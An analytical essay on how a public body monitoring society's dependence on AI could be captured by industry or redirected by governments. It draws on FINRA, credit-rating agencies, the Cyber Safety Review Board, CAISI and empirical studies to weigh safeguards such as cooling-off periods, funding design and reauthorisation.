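Regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without bribery. Suppose a rule requiring hospitals to keep a fallback for their AI systems would cost the main supplier €60 million a year and be worth €2 a year to each of a country's 60 million residents. The total benefit, €120 million a year, is twice the cost. But the supplier could spend €5 million a year fighting the rule and still save far more than that if it won, while few residents would give up an afternoon to defend the rule for €2.

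Eighty percent of American adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if that slows progress, according to an essay in Lawfare. Yet Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group that campaigns for stricter rules, told a House committee that Congress was under pressure to override state AI laws, weaken regulators and give AI developers broad immunity.

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often want regulation because the state can give them subsidies or keep out competitors. His evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where many farmers owned trucks, and tighter where railways had more to lose from trucks on short routes.

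AI companies could benefit from regulation in a similar way. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups would struggle. Suppose a dependence council required a continuity plan that cost every supplier €2 million to write. A supplier with 140 hospitals would pay about €14,000 per hospital, while a newcomer with two would pay €1 million per hospital. The rule could drive out the newcomer and leave the hospitals more reliant on one supplier.

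Capture can also happen gradually, without lobbying, and while everyone involved believes they are behaving properly. Suppose the council wants to count the hospitals that depend on an AI triage system. Only the supplier knows how often each hospital uses it, so the supplier provides the data, and its engineers suggest counting only hospitals that send at least 10,000 requests a day. The council's analysts have no better figure and accept it, which leaves out small hospitals. A year later one of the analysts takes a job with the supplier at three times her salary, and her colleagues notice. If the supplier also funds part of the council's budget, the director may be reluctant to revisit the threshold.

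Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think people allege capture too readily. To prove it, a critic would have to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted to cause the shift. They distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Weak capture is a reason to repair a regulator, and they argue that safeguards can limit it. One chapter of their book examines American states that fund advocates to represent consumers before insurance regulators.

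The difference matters for a council that also risks giving false reassurance. Suppose its clean reports make unrepaired weaknesses 20% more damaging. A captured council that still got 30% of weaknesses repaired would do more good than harm, so its capture would be weak. If it got only 10% repaired, the country would be better off without it.

A dependence council would be vulnerable to capture because a few companies hold the usage data and profit from wide adoption. Its other sources have interests too. A hospital director who bought an AI triage system and cut nursing posts would be reluctant to report that staff can no longer work without it. One advantage the council would have over a body that tests AI models is that AI companies do not employ most of the experts it needs.

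### The dispute over a FINRA for AI

Hassabis's plan for a standards body funded by AI companies has made industry funding a current issue. The body would be modeled on FINRA, which oversees more than 3,200 American brokerage firms. Those firms fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. The essay published by the Council on Foreign Relations compares evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to credit-rating agencies, which earn fees from the companies whose bonds they rate and which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

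There is good evidence that who paid the fees affected the ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, reports that while only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's.

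The evidence on FINRA itself is weaker. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerages over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

The most specific complaint concerns firms with long records of misconduct. FINRA says its Rule 4111, in force since January 2022, lets it impose extra obligations on firms with far more signs of trouble than others of similar size. When it proposed the rule, it expected 61 firms to qualify, 55 small and six mid-sized, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra rogue broker rule would affect 61 firms*. Longo reported that 1.3% of member firms, none of them large, met the preliminary criteria in 2019.

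From June 2023, FINRA could also mark these firms as "restricted" in its public database. A consultancy, SLCG, later searched the records of nearly 3,400 active firms and found none with the label, according to Rozen. If 1.3% had still met the criteria, about 44 firms would have been candidates. SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. FINRA declined to say whether it had restricted any firms and said its evaluations were continuing.

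These figures do not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. SLCG sells expert testimony in investment disputes, so it has an interest in the subject. Meeting the criteria only starts a multi-step review, and some firms may have improved before it ended. Large firms may be absent because they behave better or because the criteria suit them. Critics have shown that FINRA was slow to use a new power, but not that brokerages caused the delay.

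FINRA has critics on both sides. At a congressional hearing in December 2023, Representative Ann Wagner called it too powerful and too timid, according to InvestmentNews' *Bipartisan lawmakers bash Finra* (2023). The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends a similar body for AI, although a year earlier the newspaper had published a case for abolishing FINRA and bodies like it.

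Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, replies that good design can limit capture. His main remedy is competition between the industry's regulatory body and the agency that supervises it. If the industry body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the agency could impose its own. Companies would have a reason to act because they would usually prefer to write the rule themselves. The threat works only while the agency is willing to carry it out, which depends on the government of the day.

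### Governments that redirect or close a monitor

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta gives government abuse of a safety body the same weight as capture by industry. A government could use the body to pressure companies into cooperating with its intelligence services or to punish companies out of political favour, and it could misuse the data the body holds. He warns that a reporting system that companies join voluntarily under one government could pass unchanged to a more hostile one. TechCentral reported that, after the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, called the export-control order a "standing policy tool" that Washington could use against any inconvenient AI company.

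A government can also stop a monitor's work by removing its members. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021 to investigate major cyberattacks. Its members were officials and private security experts, and it had no power to punish anyone. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into the email of senior American officials, and criticised the company's security culture. In January 2025, in the first days of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. This ended the board's investigation of Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The dismissals are weak evidence that anyone wanted to stop that investigation, because they applied to every committee at once.

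The US Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models and develop safety guidance. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it the extra task of opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Mehta says the centre now concentrates on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. It still tests models, and an elected government is entitled to change its priorities. But if the institute had been tracking society's dependence on AI, the narrower focus would probably have ended that work even if nobody had criticised its findings.

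In both cases the executive branch had created the body without a law from Congress, so it could change the body or remove its members without Congress. A law would make a dependence council harder to close, but it could no longer protect the members of most American agencies from dismissal. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason, although Congress had allowed dismissal only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. The dissent listed other agencies whose members' protection is now in doubt, including the SEC, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026).

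The Court left two possible exceptions. The first is the Federal Reserve. In a separate, narrow ruling on the same day, the Court ruled against the administration's attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The second is offices with no executive power. The justices distinguished the power to enforce the law from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress legislate, but did not decide how far this exception extends.

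An American dependence council might therefore have to choose between independence and power. If it only gathered facts and reported to Congress, a law protecting its members from dismissal might survive in court. If it could order hospitals to keep a fallback or impose stricter duties on suppliers, the president could probably dismiss its members at will, and their only protection would be the kind of unenforceable promise Sunstein suggested. These limits come from the American constitution, and other countries could give a council such powers and still protect its members.

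Thomas sees a private board as a way around the ruling, because a president cannot dismiss the directors of a non-profit organisation. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, answers that FINRA is unconstitutional because its officers enforce federal law without being appointed as the constitution requires. His organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, made the same argument to a court in 2026, but this is one side's position in litigation, not a ruling.

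The history of securities regulation suggests that government control over a private regulator can also grow, a problem described in an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In 1934 Congress left the stock exchanges to govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. After gaps appeared, Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions in 1975. Courts also require a private body with coercive power to answer to a public one. Thomas accepts this and would let the supervising agency veto board members and approve the budget. A president who controls the agency could then influence the board without dismissing anyone.

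### When the council uses the systems it watches

A council on AI dependence could itself come to depend on AI. It would receive thousands of reports from hospitals, courts and companies, and an AI model could sort them more cheaply than staff could. FINRA is already building generative AI into its regulatory work.

Using commercial AI assistants to read reports would give suppliers a new kind of influence over the council. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to US government agencies for $1 for a year. If the council accepted such an offer and cut the staff who read its reports, a later price rise would leave it with a large bill or a large backlog, and the company setting the price would be one it monitors. A withdrawal like the one in June 2026 could also disable the council just when ministers needed its advice.

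Banning AI from the council would protect it from becoming dependent, but might leave it too slow to be useful. The council could instead apply its own tests to itself. For one week each quarter, staff could analyse a sample of reports without AI, and the council could publish how much longer they took and how often their conclusions differed from those reached with AI. If the work took twice as long in the second year as in the first, that would be evidence that staff were losing the skill.

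### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Cooling-off periods make officials wait a year or more after leaving before they join the industry they oversaw, so that they have less reason to favour firms that might hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. There is less evidence on how much a waiting period reduces such favours. Waiting periods also make recruitment harder, because skilled people may refuse a job that limits where they can work next.

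Rules on past employment also carry a political risk. The Trump administration dropped its original choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn, and the next head resigned after about three months. A ban on recent industry employees, though intended to prevent capture, would also give a government a respectable reason to reject an expert it disliked. A council could avoid this by setting the rule in law, with the same waiting period for every company.

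In-house technical staff let a monitor check what companies tell it. In the triage example, an analyst who understood usage data could have seen that the threshold of 10,000 requests excluded small hospitals. The main obstacle is money. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so CAISI's budget of roughly $10 million would pay for ten engineers, with nothing left for other expenses. A dependence council would need fewer AI engineers than a body that tests models, and could hire statisticians and former hospital managers for much less.

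The case for in-house staff is based more on reasoning than on measured results. Such staff may also be losing legal protection in the United States. The legal scholar Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Slaughter ruling's language was exceptionally broad and made no exception for civil service rules, although other precedents still protect federal workers.

Mixed boards put industry representatives beside independent members. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so if the industry governors vote together, they need one public governor to tie a vote and two to win it 12 to 10. The Council on Foreign Relations essay calls the risk "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. Thomas would also require a majority of both the industry governors and the independent ones to approve each new member. Both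 sides would respect the resulting board, but six of the ten industry governors could block any independent candidate they feared.

The Cyber Safety Review Board shows that a body with members from both government and industry can still criticize a company. Its usual deputy chair was a Google executive, and another member stood in for her when the board examined Microsoft, Google's competitor. One report is little evidence, though, and the board's mixed membership did not prevent its shutdown in 2025.

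Statutory funding protects a monitor from yearly bargaining over its budget, which is why Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom the president had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment. Guaranteed funding therefore offers limited protection if the government controls the person who collects it. Relying on yearly votes is no safer. In 1995 Congress ended funding for its own Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on new technology for more than two decades, and the office closed.

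Thomas proposes a levy on companies that supply computing power, with upper and lower limits set by law, so that no AI developer would pay directly. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon supply much of that power and also sell AI. The council's income would also rise as society used more AI, which would help it handle a growing workload but give its managers a reason not to discourage use. The Council on Foreign Relations essay offers a cleaner division, in which only non-industry money pays for writing the standards and companies pay for shared testing equipment. For a dependence council, taxpayers could pay for choosing the indicators, and companies could pay for the secure systems that carry their data.

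Several monitors with different funders would be harder to influence than one, for the same reason that hospitals using unrelated AI systems are unlikely to make the same mistakes at the same time. If one ministry funded all the monitors, it could pressure them all at once.

Bank supervision provides evidence for using a second examiner as a safeguard. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, which allows researchers to compare how strict they are. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), found that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state ones. Banks failed more often in states whose own supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones, which suggests that the leniency did harm.

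Adding monitors can make oversight worse if the monitored organisations choose and pay them. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn showed in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that when the rating agency Fitch became a serious competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and less accurate. The Cato Institute essay proposes several private evaluators, each under a different federal agency, and concedes that companies might look for the most lenient one.

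Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment run with the state's regulator on 473 plants. About half of the plants were randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment achieved by itself, but it is the strongest evidence for any of these safeguards. It favours the Californian idea of letting the state choose each AI company's auditor over the White House accord, under which companies hire their own.

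Mehta proposes periodic reauthorisation in case a hostile government takes control of the monitor. Its powers would expire unless the legislature renewed them. Two American laws that expired in the summer of 2015 show the benefits and drawbacks of this approach. One was a provision that partly authorised the government's bulk collection of telephone records. It lapsed on 1 June, and the next day Congress passed a replacement that ended bulk collection. A court had ruled against the programme the month before, but the deadline forced Congress to decide.

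A month later the charter of the Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers buy American goods, also expired. Most members of the House supported renewal, but opponents in key positions blocked a vote until October, and the bank could not approve new loans until December. The need for reauthorisation let a minority suspend an institution that most legislators wanted to keep. A dependence council would be an easier target, because its reports would annoy AI companies and ministries, and few voters would notice if they stopped.

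A legislature could reduce the conflict by making only the council's riskiest powers expire. The council's right to demand usage records might lapse every five years unless renewed, while its staff, surveys and duty to publish would continue until the legislature voted to abolish them.
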